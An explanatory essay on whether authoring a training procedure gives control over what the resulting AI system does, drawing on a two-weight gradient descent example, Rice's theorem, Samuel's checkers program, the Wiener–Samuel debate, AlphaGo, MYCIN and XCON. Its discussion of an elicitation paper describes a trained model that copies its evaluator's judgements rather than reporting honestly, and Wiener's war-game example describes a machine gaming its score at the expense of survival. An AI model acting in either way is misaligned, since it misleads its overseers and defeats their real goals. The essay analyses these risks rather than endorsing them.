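# Does writing the training procedure give designers control over what an AI system does?

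## From writing a process to controlling its product

For much of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers wrote the rules a program followed, such as rules for diagnosing an infection. For most current systems, engineers instead write a *training procedure*, which specifies the form of a mathematical model, its starting values, the data, a score to raise or lower, a rule for adjusting the model, and the order of the stages. A computer then runs the procedure, sometimes for months, to produce the system that people use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are made this way.

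People disagree about how much say over the finished system this authorship gives. One common line of reasoning holds that it gives full control, and it runs in three steps:

1. People wrote the training procedure.
2. The training procedure determines the system.
3. So people control what the system does.

Ada Lovelace voiced a version of this idea in 1843, and it has serious defenders. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people determine robots' goals and behaviour, even if only "by specifying how they acquire their own intelligence". The investor Marc Andreessen described AI as code "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2023). The columnist Michael Hiltzik wrote in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that everything an AI system does comes down at some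 level to human activity.

Part of Bryson's argument is that people should answer for the machines they build and own, as they answer for any other tool. One can accept this claim and still doubt the conclusion about control, because a dog's owner answers even for a bite the owner never foresaw.

The doubt is whether writing a process that determines an outcome gives the writer control over that outcome. A process can fix an outcome that its author can't foresee or choose. For example, a few dozen lines of code can compute the digits of pi. The code settles the ten-billionth digit as firmly as the first, and its author can run it to find out what that digit is, but writing the code doesn't let the author know the digit beforehand or make it a 7.

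The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, entirely rejected the same inference in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He reported that people often think a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference because it can only give out what someone has put in. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can make, but argued that they may do so only long after it has finished the job. This can happen whenever a machine works faster than its makers can analyse it, even if nothing inside it is mysterious.

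### Four parts of control

Control here means being able to get the behaviour one intends. It takes some mix of four activities, all of which are involved in baking bread. A baker *specifies* the process by writing a recipe with quantities, times and an oven temperature. Knowing that this recipe gives a dense loaf in a cold kitchen lets the baker *predict* the product. The baker *detects* a departure from the intended loaf by tapping it and hearing that the middle is still wet, and *corrects* it by putting the loaf back in the oven or changing tomorrow's recipe.

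Specifying a process, predicting its result, detecting faults and correcting them are separate abilities. A novice who copies a master baker's recipe word for word has specified the process as exactly as the master, but can predict much less about the bread. Someone who notices a burnt crust has detected the fault too late to save that loaf. A baker with no theory of yeast can still get good bread by baking, tasting and adjusting, as people did for thousands of years. Prediction is therefore not strictly necessary for control, but a baker who can't predict how the bread will turn out needs to be able to taste it before selling it.

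Wiener used an example from neurology to distinguish detecting a problem from correcting it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the muscles and tendons don't signal the body's position to the brain. His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could halt production on any day, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The sorcerer's apprentice has the opposite problem. He sees the flood, but he might drown while looking up the charm that stops the broom.

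Distinguishing the four activities makes Hiltzik's column easier to judge. Writing about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, he said that the systems were still under their handlers' control, but also that the handlers had "taken their eyes off the ball". Both statements can be true if control means that somebody could have stopped the agents. But if it means that the handlers were getting what they intended, their inattention is a reason to think they had lost control.

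### What designers write and what training adds

A *program* is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. In the older kind of AI system, a *rule* is an instruction such as "if the patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, record a fever". When such a system does something odd, an engineer can look for the rule responsible.

A trained *model* is a program containing adjustable numbers called *weights*. For example, a formula might estimate the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, then adding the results. Engineers write the formula, and training sets the two numbers. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can have hundreds of billions of weights, none of them entered by hand.

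Training adjusts the weights to raise or lower a quantity called the *objective*. For the house formula, it might be the average gap between estimated and actual prices. Often the objective is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The usual way to lower an error is *gradient descent*. For each weight, the computer works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process, perhaps millions of times.

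*Reinforcement learning* suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer in advance. The model tries something and may receive a reward, and the update makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In a video game, the reward might be the score.

Language models go through both kinds of training, in stages described by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. If it gives "the" a high probability of following "to be or not to", the error is high, and the update makes "be" more likely next time. After this stage, the model can predict text but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. The later stages, called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the updates make the kind of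 answer they preferred more likely.

Researchers can inspect every part of a training run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists these parts as the network's form, the data, the objective, the update rule and the starting values, and points out that researchers can record every weight at every step. According to the paper, training is hard to understand because these parts interact in complex ways. The common phrase "black box" is therefore a little misleading, since researchers can see what is inside.

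The training objective also does not cover everything the designers care about. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as lowering the error on a finite set of examples, and learning as lowering the expected error over the whole range of cases from which those examples came. Designers can only write down the first kind of error, because they do not have the other cases. A model's behaviour on inputs it was not trained on is its *generalisation*, and this makes up most of the behaviour that designers will have to deal with.

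### A model with two weights

The smallest example of the gap fits on half a page. A model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and answers

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The designers have a single training case: for the input (1, 1), the right answer is 1. The objective is the squared error on that case,

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero error, so all such pairs are equally good by the objective. Examples are (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5) and (100, −99).

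Gradient descent still ends at one particular pair of weights. The slope of L is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) with respect to either weight. With a step size of 0.1, each update therefore adds −0.2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) to both weights, so their difference, w₁ − w₂, keeps its starting value for the whole run. The two runs below differ only in their starting weights.

| Step | Weights, starting at (0, 0) | Weights, starting at (1, −1) | Answer to (1, 1) in both runs |
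|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | (1.2, −0.8) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (0.32, 0.32) | (1.32, −0.68) | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0.392, 0.392) | (1.392, −0.608) | 0.784 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |

On the new input (1, 0), one finished model outputs 0.5 and the other outputs 1.5. Both fit the training data perfectly, and their errors were identical at every training step, so an engineer who watched only the error could not tell the runs apart.

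This is *underdetermination*: several different behaviours fit the training data and objective equally well. Writing d for the starting value of w₁ − w₂, the trained model's answer to any input is

(x₁ + x₂)/2 + d(x₁ − x₂)/2.

The training case determined the part (x₁ + x₂)/2, and the starting point determined the part involving d. The part involving d vanishes when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so every run outputs 2 for the input (2, 2), even though the training data didn't include that input. When x₁ and x₂ differ, the output still depends on the starting point.

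The training procedure as a whole determined the behaviour, although the objective alone did not, and designers who do the algebra can use this. Suppose they want the answer 0.8 to the input (1, 0). They can start at (0.6, 0), which makes d equal to 0.6, and training will end at (0.8, 0.2). Or they can add a second training case with 0.8 as the target for that input, and training will end at (0.8, 0.2) from any start. If they do neither, the answer will be whatever the starting values happen to produce. In real training runs, a random number generator usually draws those values, so the procedure would fix d without anyone having chosen it.

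The result holds well beyond two weights. *Direction Matters* (2020) states that in weighted-sum models like this one, gradient descent never moves the weights at right angles to the data, so with a suitable step size it ends at the zero-error solution nearest to its start. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a version for runs that start from zero, then shows that the solution depends on more than the starting point. Take the training case (1, 2) with target 1. From zero, gradient descent on the weights heads for (0.2, 0.4). If the designers instead write each weight as the square of another number and start very close to zero, training heads for (0, 0.5). The data and the error formula are the same, and many programmers would regard the change as mere notation. Zhao calls such built-in leanings *implicit regularisation* and warns against taking the term to mean that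 the model will do well on new cases.

### From two weights to billions

The algebra extends to some more complex models, though not to a chatbot. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies a small network whose output is no longer a simple weighted sum. There too the run ends at the zero-error solution closest to its start, and a formula gives that end point in advance. Runs from other random starts also reached zero error, but at different points from the calculated one. A survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), describes other quantities that, like w₁ − w₂, stay constant throughout idealised training and so tie the starting values to the solution reached.

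For systems of practical size, Simon and colleagues call the prospect of a theory that follows individual weights "all but hopeless". They are still optimistic, and expect a theory of aggregates, much as physics describes the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. This approach already has successes, such as formulas that predict the average error of certain simplified networks on new data. Such a theory would be valuable, but it would not give designers the kind of knowledge that was available for the two-weight model. An engineer who knows that a model will get 97 answers in 100 right does not yet know which three it will get wrong, or how. Designers cannot make such predictions in 2026, and whether better theory will allow them to is an open question.

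Underdetermination also takes forms that matter more than 0.5 against 1.5. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine training a model to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, with a human engineer supplying the labels. Suppose every label in the training data is right. Two policies then score perfectly: give the correct label, or give the label that the engineer would give. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is where one would most want the model's help. (If training produced a model that competently did the wrong one of these on new code, that would be a case of *goal misgeneralisation*.)

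From this they prove an impossibility result. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce an agent that reproduces the evaluator's judgements instead of an honest agent.

The theorem shows that correct feedback on behaviour is not enough by itself to guarantee a good outcome, but its "may" leaves open how often the bad outcome occurs. It also assumes that training is "indifferent" between solutions. Gradient descent on the two-weight model was not indifferent between the zero-error pairs, since from a known start it always ended at the same one. If designers could show that a large training run favoured honesty, the theorem would not apply to it, but at present nobody can do that calculation for a large language model.

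### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

An author who cannot predict what the process will produce might hope to have a computer check that the finished program will always behave as intended. Such checks have a mathematical limit, which people often overstate.

The simplest case is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

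*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this from stopping to behaviour in general. Suppose a property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't. Then no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is answering 7 to every input. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then answers 7 whatever the input. The new program has the property exactly when P stops, so a method that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem.

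*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI safety because safety concerns what a system does. It also notes that facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states, fall outside the theorem and are decidable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a related result by Agarwal for trained networks. For architectures that can carry out any computation, no general method decides whether a system has a given non-trivial safety property over all its inputs. For feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of steps and then stop, the question can be answered in principle, but it is NP-hard, so on the worst cases every known method becomes impractically slow as the network grows. The paper adds that checking a system while it runs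 does not avoid the problem in general, because no method always decides whether a sufficiently expressive system's next action will cause harm.

All of these results are about whole classes of programs. They don't show that any particular program is impossible to check, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* itself accepts that narrow problems may be solvable. Rice's theorem applies to programs people wrote line by line just as much as to trained ones, yet programmers prove things about their own programs, often by writing them in a form that makes the proof easy.

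The two-weight models are easy to check. Suppose the answer must lie between 0 and 1 whenever both inputs do. The possible inputs fill a square, and a weighted sum reaches its largest and smallest values at the corners, so four calculations are enough to check infinitely many inputs. The model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 at the corners, which proves that it meets the requirement. The model with weights (1.5, −0.5) fails because it gives 1.5 at (1, 0) and −0.5 at (0, 1).

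## The checkers program that beat its author

In 1843, Ada Lovelace described what Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine would be able to do. Babbage had designed it as a general-purpose mechanical computer but never finished building it. Lovelace wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is about a machine carrying out procedures that somebody knows how to write down, and she did not say that the person who writes a procedure will know what it leads to.

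Turing (1950) treated the remark as an objection to the idea that machines might think, and recast it as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated in a hurry. For instance, he might suppose that the voltage at two points was the same and then forget that he had only supposed it. He thought the opposite view came from a fallacy especially common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that someone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that assumption is false, someone can know every line of a program without knowing what it will output.

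Turing had a program running on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried, and he too had to run the program to get that result.

Later in the same paper, Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine, but still to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also saw that if the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the machine can't exceed roughly the number of them. A hundred yes-or-no signals carry at most a hundred bits, about as much as a dozen characters in a text file. The rest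 of the machine's behaviour has to come from its starting design or its experience.

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing answered a different point from the one Lovelace made. Surprise is different from originality, since a rainbow can surprise people without originating anything and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody. She calls a surprise trivial if it comes only from our limited ability to store and process information, as Turing's surprise at the voltages did. On her account, originating something takes an effort to challenge expectations shared with other people while still making sense to them. She sees no such effort in current machines and concludes that Lovelace was right.

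That seems a fair criticism of Turing's translation. But for control, trivial surprises matter as much as any other kind. If a bridge collapses because an engineer misplaced a decimal point, the engineer has had a trivial surprise in Delacroix's sense. Designers can fail to foresee what their machines do even if Lovelace is right that machines originate nothing.

### How the program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a checkers (draughts) program working in 1952 and, by 1955, a version that learned. He described his experiments in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Checkers has simple rules but too many possible lines of play for a computer to examine them all. Samuel estimated that it would have to consider about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

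His program looked a few moves ahead instead, gave each resulting position a score, and worked backwards. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between positions scoring +10 and −20 for the program, and move B lets the opponent choose between +3 and +5. The program assumes the opponent will pick the lowest-scoring position, so A is worth −20, B is worth +3, and it plays B. In the opening it normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It went further if a capture was pending, but never beyond twenty moves.

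The score was a weighted sum, like the house-price formula but with more terms. Each term measured the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel supplied 38 of these terms, and the formula used 16 at a time, with the other 22 in reserve. He did not supply their weights, or even say whether a feature was good or bad for the side that had it. The one exception was a separate term for being ahead in pieces, which he fixed so that learning could not alter it.

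To set the other weights, the program compared two scores. One was the formula's score for a position during play. The other was the score it got for the same line of play a move later, by looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the formula had undervalued the position, so the terms that had counted in the position's favour probably deserved more weight. For each term, the program kept a running figure c between −1 and 1, which recorded how well the term's sign had matched the direction of the error:

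new c = old c + (s − old c)/N,

where s is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. At the start N was 16, so a term with c = 0.5 went up to about 0.53 after a match and down to about 0.41 after a mismatch. N later grew in steps to 256, which made each new move count for less.

The program then turned these figures into weights. The term with the largest figure got the maximum weight, and the others got smaller weights in powers of two. If one term's figure was 3.5 times another's, its weight was 8 times as large. Terms with negative figures got negative weights. After each move, the program gave a mark to the term with the weakest figure, and it replaced any term that reached eight marks with one from the reserve list.

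The program did most of this learning by playing itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its formula after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost three games, the program set the weight of the leading term in Alpha's formula to zero, to keep it from getting stuck. Samuel's first test series lasted 28 games and started with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally.

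| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes among the leading terms | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 won, 4 lost | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 won, 1 lost | at least 8 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 won, 2 lost | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 won, 5 lost | at least 4 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

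Alpha lost more of the last seven games than it won, although the play was the best of the series. Beta adopted Alpha's formula after each Alpha win, so the opponent was improving too, and the win record alone was misleading. At least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two of them lost the lead and later regained it with their signs reversed, so a feature that had counted in a player's favour now counted against it. After repairs to the learning procedure, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against a strict comparison, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of these tests.

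All of these games were between two copies of the program, so they don't show that it could beat a person. There is less evidence that it could. Samuel states in the abstract of his 1959 paper that a computer can learn to play better than the person who wrote the program, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. Wiener writes in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964) that after a day or so of learning, the machine beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period. But by Samuel's own account he was no checkers expert, and he could win again with a little more instruction and practice.

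### What Samuel fixed by hand

Much of the 1959 paper describes faults that Samuel found and fixed. One version of the program stored positions from earlier games along with their scores. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so every available move led to a winning score, and the program had no basis for preferring a move that made progress. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay. Another fault appeared when the opponent blundered. The program's prospects improved, and the learning procedure gave credit to terms in the scoring formula that had nothing to do with the blunder. Samuel made the program adjust its weights more cautiously whenever the game had gone better than the formula predicted.

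In a footnote, Samuel also pointed out a flaw in the objective. The learning procedure adjusted the scoring formula to make the current position's score agree with the score from looking ahead. A formula that only counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly, because the number of squares never changes, but it would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel added that his compulsory piece term prevented this.

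That term gave him a great deal of control over the result because its sign, in effect, helped define the task. If he reversed the sign, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning could then only make it better at giving them away.

### The exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener and Samuel argued about the meaning of such programs in the journal *Science* in 1960, when many people were worried about automation. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later. In his May article, Wiener wrote that learning machines could outplay their programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours, and so they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He granted that the list of features such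 a machine could consider might be rigid, but he thought its tactics could be quite unforeseen, and he saw originality even in the detailed weighting of its strategy. He also wrote that this way of programming takes away the designer's effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, which added to his worry that understanding would come too late.

Samuel replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages from his reply, in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who disagreed, he thought, must believe either in magic or that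 the human will is an illusion.

Samuel and Wiener meant different things by control. Samuel argued that people had specified all of the machine's behaviour, directly or through rules. Wiener asked whether the maker could tell what the machine would do and step in soon enough to change it. One can accept Samuel's account of where the behaviour came from and still agree with Wiener about the maker's foresight.

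The phrase "put in" fits Samuel's own program only loosely. He had presented it as an achievement that the program could start from terms "whose correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified". He put in a rule for finding the weights, so he put in the weights only in the sense that someone who writes a program to compute pi puts in its ten-billionth digit. Inferring "I control the results" from "I specified the rules" requires assuming that a person who knows the rules also sees their consequences, which Turing had called a fallacy.

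Samuel had a much stronger case on the purpose of the program. The give-away example shows that he decided, by choosing one sign, whether the program would learn to win or to lose, and nothing in the self-play games could overturn his choice. He could also stop the program, change its settings or return it to an earlier state. Above all, he had been trying for years, in his spare time, to write a program that would learn to play well, so it is a little odd to describe its success as an escape.

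Wiener's claim is also easy to defend because of the word "completely", since hardly anyone has completely effective control of anything. His real worry was about speed. Checkers was not a test of this, because the program took about 30 seconds per move and no harm was done if Samuel didn't work out why he had lost until the next day.

Wiener returned to the argument in 1964. He wrote that the designer had, in one sense, built all of the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty beating his own program. This argument proves less than Wiener wanted, because a program that never learns can also beat its author by checking thousands of positions while the author checks a few. Samuel might have known every weight in the formula and still have lost. His defeats show that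 he couldn't work out the moves in time, which may have been due as much to the program's search as to its learning.

Samuel's later experience is better evidence for Wiener. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he replaced the weighted sum with a more elaborate scheme and reported that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters. He expected the new scheme to prove vastly superior with more learning. According to his draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), this never happened. The program started promisingly, but even players below master level found weaknesses and steered it into positions where it did very badly. Samuel had written both the program and its learning procedure, yet he had not predicted these failures, and for some time he could not see how to correct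 them.

None of this changed Samuel's mind about Wiener. In 1962 he had called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that the computer's large contribution to progress had shown his fears to be mostly unjustified. That contribution is evidence against Wiener's gloomier expectations, but it has less bearing on his point about learning machines, because most of the computers involved ran programs that did not learn.

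### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, won four out of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. Delacroix recounts that no Go expert had anticipated the move's value, and that it made experts reconsider widely shared strategic assumptions.

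It may seem strange that people could expect AlphaGo to win and yet have no idea how it would do so. But consider a club player who could say in advance where AlphaGo would move in any position. That player could simply make those moves, and would then play as well as AlphaGo. Someone who plays much worse than the program therefore can't foresee all its moves by thinking about the game. (DeepMind's engineers could run a copy of the program to see what it would do, but that is a way of getting the answer from the machine.)

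Forecasting the result requires different evidence. The same club player can look up AlphaGo's earlier games, see that it has beaten much stronger opponents, and conclude that it will win this one too. Similarly, passengers with a good taxi driver in a strange city expect to reach the station even though they can't predict any of the turns.

Samuel had a measure of this kind for his own program. He had it follow published games between strong players, and at each turn compared its opinion with the move in the book. If L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the book move, and H is the number that it rated above, the measure is

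C = (L − H)/(L + H).

If the program rated eight moves below the book move and two above it, for example, C would be 0.6. Samuel could use averages of C to measure how closely a scoring formula agreed with expert judgement, but not to predict what the program would play in any particular position. The formulas he tried for his early program had averages from 0.2 to about 0.6, and he chose the best.

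AlphaGo therefore supports part of Samuel's reply to Wiener. Its designers trained it to win, and it won. Move 37 surprised the experts, but it served the purpose the designers had given the program. If control means getting the behaviour one intends, the designers had a good deal of control over the result, even though they didn't choose or foresee the move. Delacroix goes further in Samuel's direction. She points out that move 37 was one of the many moves the rules already allowed, and she credits the experts, not the program, with seeing what it meant.

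The concession holds only if winning is what the designers wanted. This is easy to arrange in Go and checkers, because the rules determine who has won and a strange way of winning does no harm. Wiener contrasted such games with the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nothing counts as winning and nobody can learn to play well.

Wiener's 1960 article describes a more worrying case, in which the score is clear but measures the wrong thing. He thought it quite possible that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, he warned, the machine could well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" and sacrificed everything else, including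 national survival. The officers in charge might correctly predict that the machine would win every exercise and still not know whether its policy would save or destroy the country.

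## Expert systems whose every rule was written by hand

Samuel let his program find its own weights, so any loss of control might be due to the learning. Expert systems offer a way to test that. These programs, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, apply detailed knowledge of a narrow field such as blood infections or computer parts. People usually wrote all of that knowledge down as rules, many of which read almost like English. EURISKO, which wrote some of its own rules, was an exception. These hand-written systems are the most favourable case for the idea that writing a system gives people control over it, because the authors could read every rule that determined the behaviour.

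### Rules, working memory and an interpreter

Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide such a system into a set of rules, a store of facts about the case in hand, and an interpreter that picks the next rule to apply. Engineers often call the store of facts *working memory*. Suppose it records that a circuit board has no place yet and that the cabinet has a free slot. One of the rules might be:

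IF a board has no place AND there is a free slot, THEN put the board in the slot.

The interpreter compares each rule's conditions with working memory, chooses a rule whose conditions hold, and carries out that rule's action. Here the action updates working memory to record that the board has a place and the slot is full. The interpreter then starts again with the new facts, which may match different rules.

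Often several rules match at once. The interpreter might then take the first one on the list, or the one with the most detailed conditions. How it chooses can matter a great deal. Davis and King discuss a set of five rules that adds two single-digit numbers. Moving the fifth rule to the front would stop the system from adding at all, even though the wording of every rule stayed the same.

Engineers liked this design because it seemed easy to extend. In an ordinary program, one piece of code calls another by name, so a programmer who adds a procedure must also change the code that will use it. Rules in a pure rule-based system interact only by reading and changing working memory, so an engineer can add or delete one without editing the rest. Davis and King expected such a system to keep behaving reasonably even as someone removed its rules one by one.

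They also warned that a system's overall behaviour "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules". They thought this was true even for very simple tasks, because each rule affects the others only indirectly, through the facts it leaves behind. Their chapter is based on a 1977 article, so the warning predates most commercial expert systems.

### MYCIN and the strength of a rule

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing serious infections and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards from a question, such as which organism a patient had, by finding the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it and checking their conditions, prompting the doctor for any missing facts. The order of the rules usually matters little in such a system, so MYCIN largely avoided the problem with the addition rules.

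Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so most of MYCIN's rules needed a strength as well as a conclusion. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a 1984 book about the project, gives an example from the program's first version. If an organism came from the blood, is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), lives without oxygen and entered through the gut, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.9)" that it is a bacteroides. The program had prompted the person entering the rule to rate the certainty of the conclusion from 1 to 10, and that person entered 9.

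The 0.9 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 for how much a piece of evidence should change belief in a conclusion. Positive factors raise belief and negative ones lower it. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a),

so factors of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. The factor that an expert had attached to a rule stayed the same whatever other evidence had come in.

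Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, which they wrote for a workshop in 1986, argued that this was usually a mistake. People praised rules for being modular, they pointed out, but used the word for two different properties. A set of rules has *syntactic modularity* if an engineer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. It has *semantic modularity* if adding or deleting a rule also leaves the others as valid as they were. MYCIN's rules had the first property by design. For the second, every rule would have to satisfy

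CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅).

Here CF is the certainty factor that evidence E ought to give hypothesis H, e is whatever else is known, and ∅ means nothing else is known. In words, the right strength for a rule must not depend on what else is known.

Their example of how this fails uses three urns. Urn 1 holds black and white balls in equal numbers, urn 2 holds only white balls, and urn 3 holds only black balls. Someone draws balls from one of the urns, each equally likely, without looking inside, and puts each ball back before drawing again. The probabilities are as follows.

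| Balls drawn | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Urn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| White | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| White, then black | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Consider the rule "if the ball is black, then it is urn 1". Heckerman and Horvitz calculate its proper strength from the ratio

λ = (chance of the evidence if H is true) / (chance of the evidence if H is false).

When λ is at least 1, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ. On the first draw, the chance of a black ball is 1/2 from urn 1. It is also 1/2 if the urn is one of the other two, since those are equally likely and only one holds black balls. So λ is 1 and the certainty factor is 0. Drawing a white ball rules out urn 3, which leaves urn 2 as the only alternative to urn 1. Urn 2 can't produce a black ball, so λ is then infinite and the certainty factor is 1.

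The rule about the black ball should therefore have a strength of 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, so no fixed number is right for both. By symmetry, the rule about a white ball should also have a strength of 0 on the first draw. If an engineer enters 0 for both colours, the program will draw no conclusion about urn 1 after a white ball and a black one, even though the urn is then certain to be urn 1. If the engineer enters 1 for black, the program will treat urn 1 as certain after a single black ball, even though urn 3 is twice as likely.

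The engineer could fix this by adding a rule that anyone who has drawn both colours must have urn 1. But somebody has to think of that combination first, and twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways.

Adding a rule can also change how strong an existing rule should be. Heckerman and Horvitz borrow a story in which a Mr Holmes hears from his neighbour that his burglar alarm is ringing, then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set it off. The report makes the alarm much weaker evidence of a burglary. If Holmes had written a rule that inferred a burglary from an alarm, and later added rules about earthquakes and radio reports, he would have to revise the strength he had given the first rule.

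Such cases are common. Heckerman and Horvitz report that fixed strengths of this kind are incompatible with learning from several pieces of evidence whenever there are more than two rival hypotheses and exactly one is true. MYCIN's list of possible organisms had 120 names, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book.

They make an exception for purely deductive rules, which hold with certainty, such as "if A and B are parallel lines, then A and B do not intersect". Nothing added to the system can weaken this rule except another rule that contradicts it. For uncertain reasoning, they recommend diagrams that show which facts influence which. An engineer who adds a fact to such a diagram has to reconsider only the probabilities of the facts it directly influences.

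MYCIN's builders had assumed that an expert could always write a new rule without looking at the existing ones. *Knowledge Engineering* lists this among the assumptions they had to qualify. Some experts did better when they could see similar rules, largely because it was hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. Experts also sometimes needed to understand how the program would use a rule and combine certainty factors, which the team had hoped to spare them.

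Even so, MYCIN made excellent decisions in the studies that tested it, though the team never carried out its plan to try it on hospital wards. The urn example shows that a fixed certainty factor can be badly wrong, but not that MYCIN's factors usually were. The team found many of MYCIN's errors by running cases, and this testing contributed a lot to its good results.

### XCON, from 250 rules to 6,200

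Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, let customers choose the parts of their machines. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components, and customers often ordered parts that would not work together or left out parts they needed. DEC had tried and failed three times to check orders automatically with conventional software. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. It completed each order and drew diagrams of where the parts should go.

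McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) recounts that his prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules. DEC then had six experts check its work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and DEC began using the program in January 1980.

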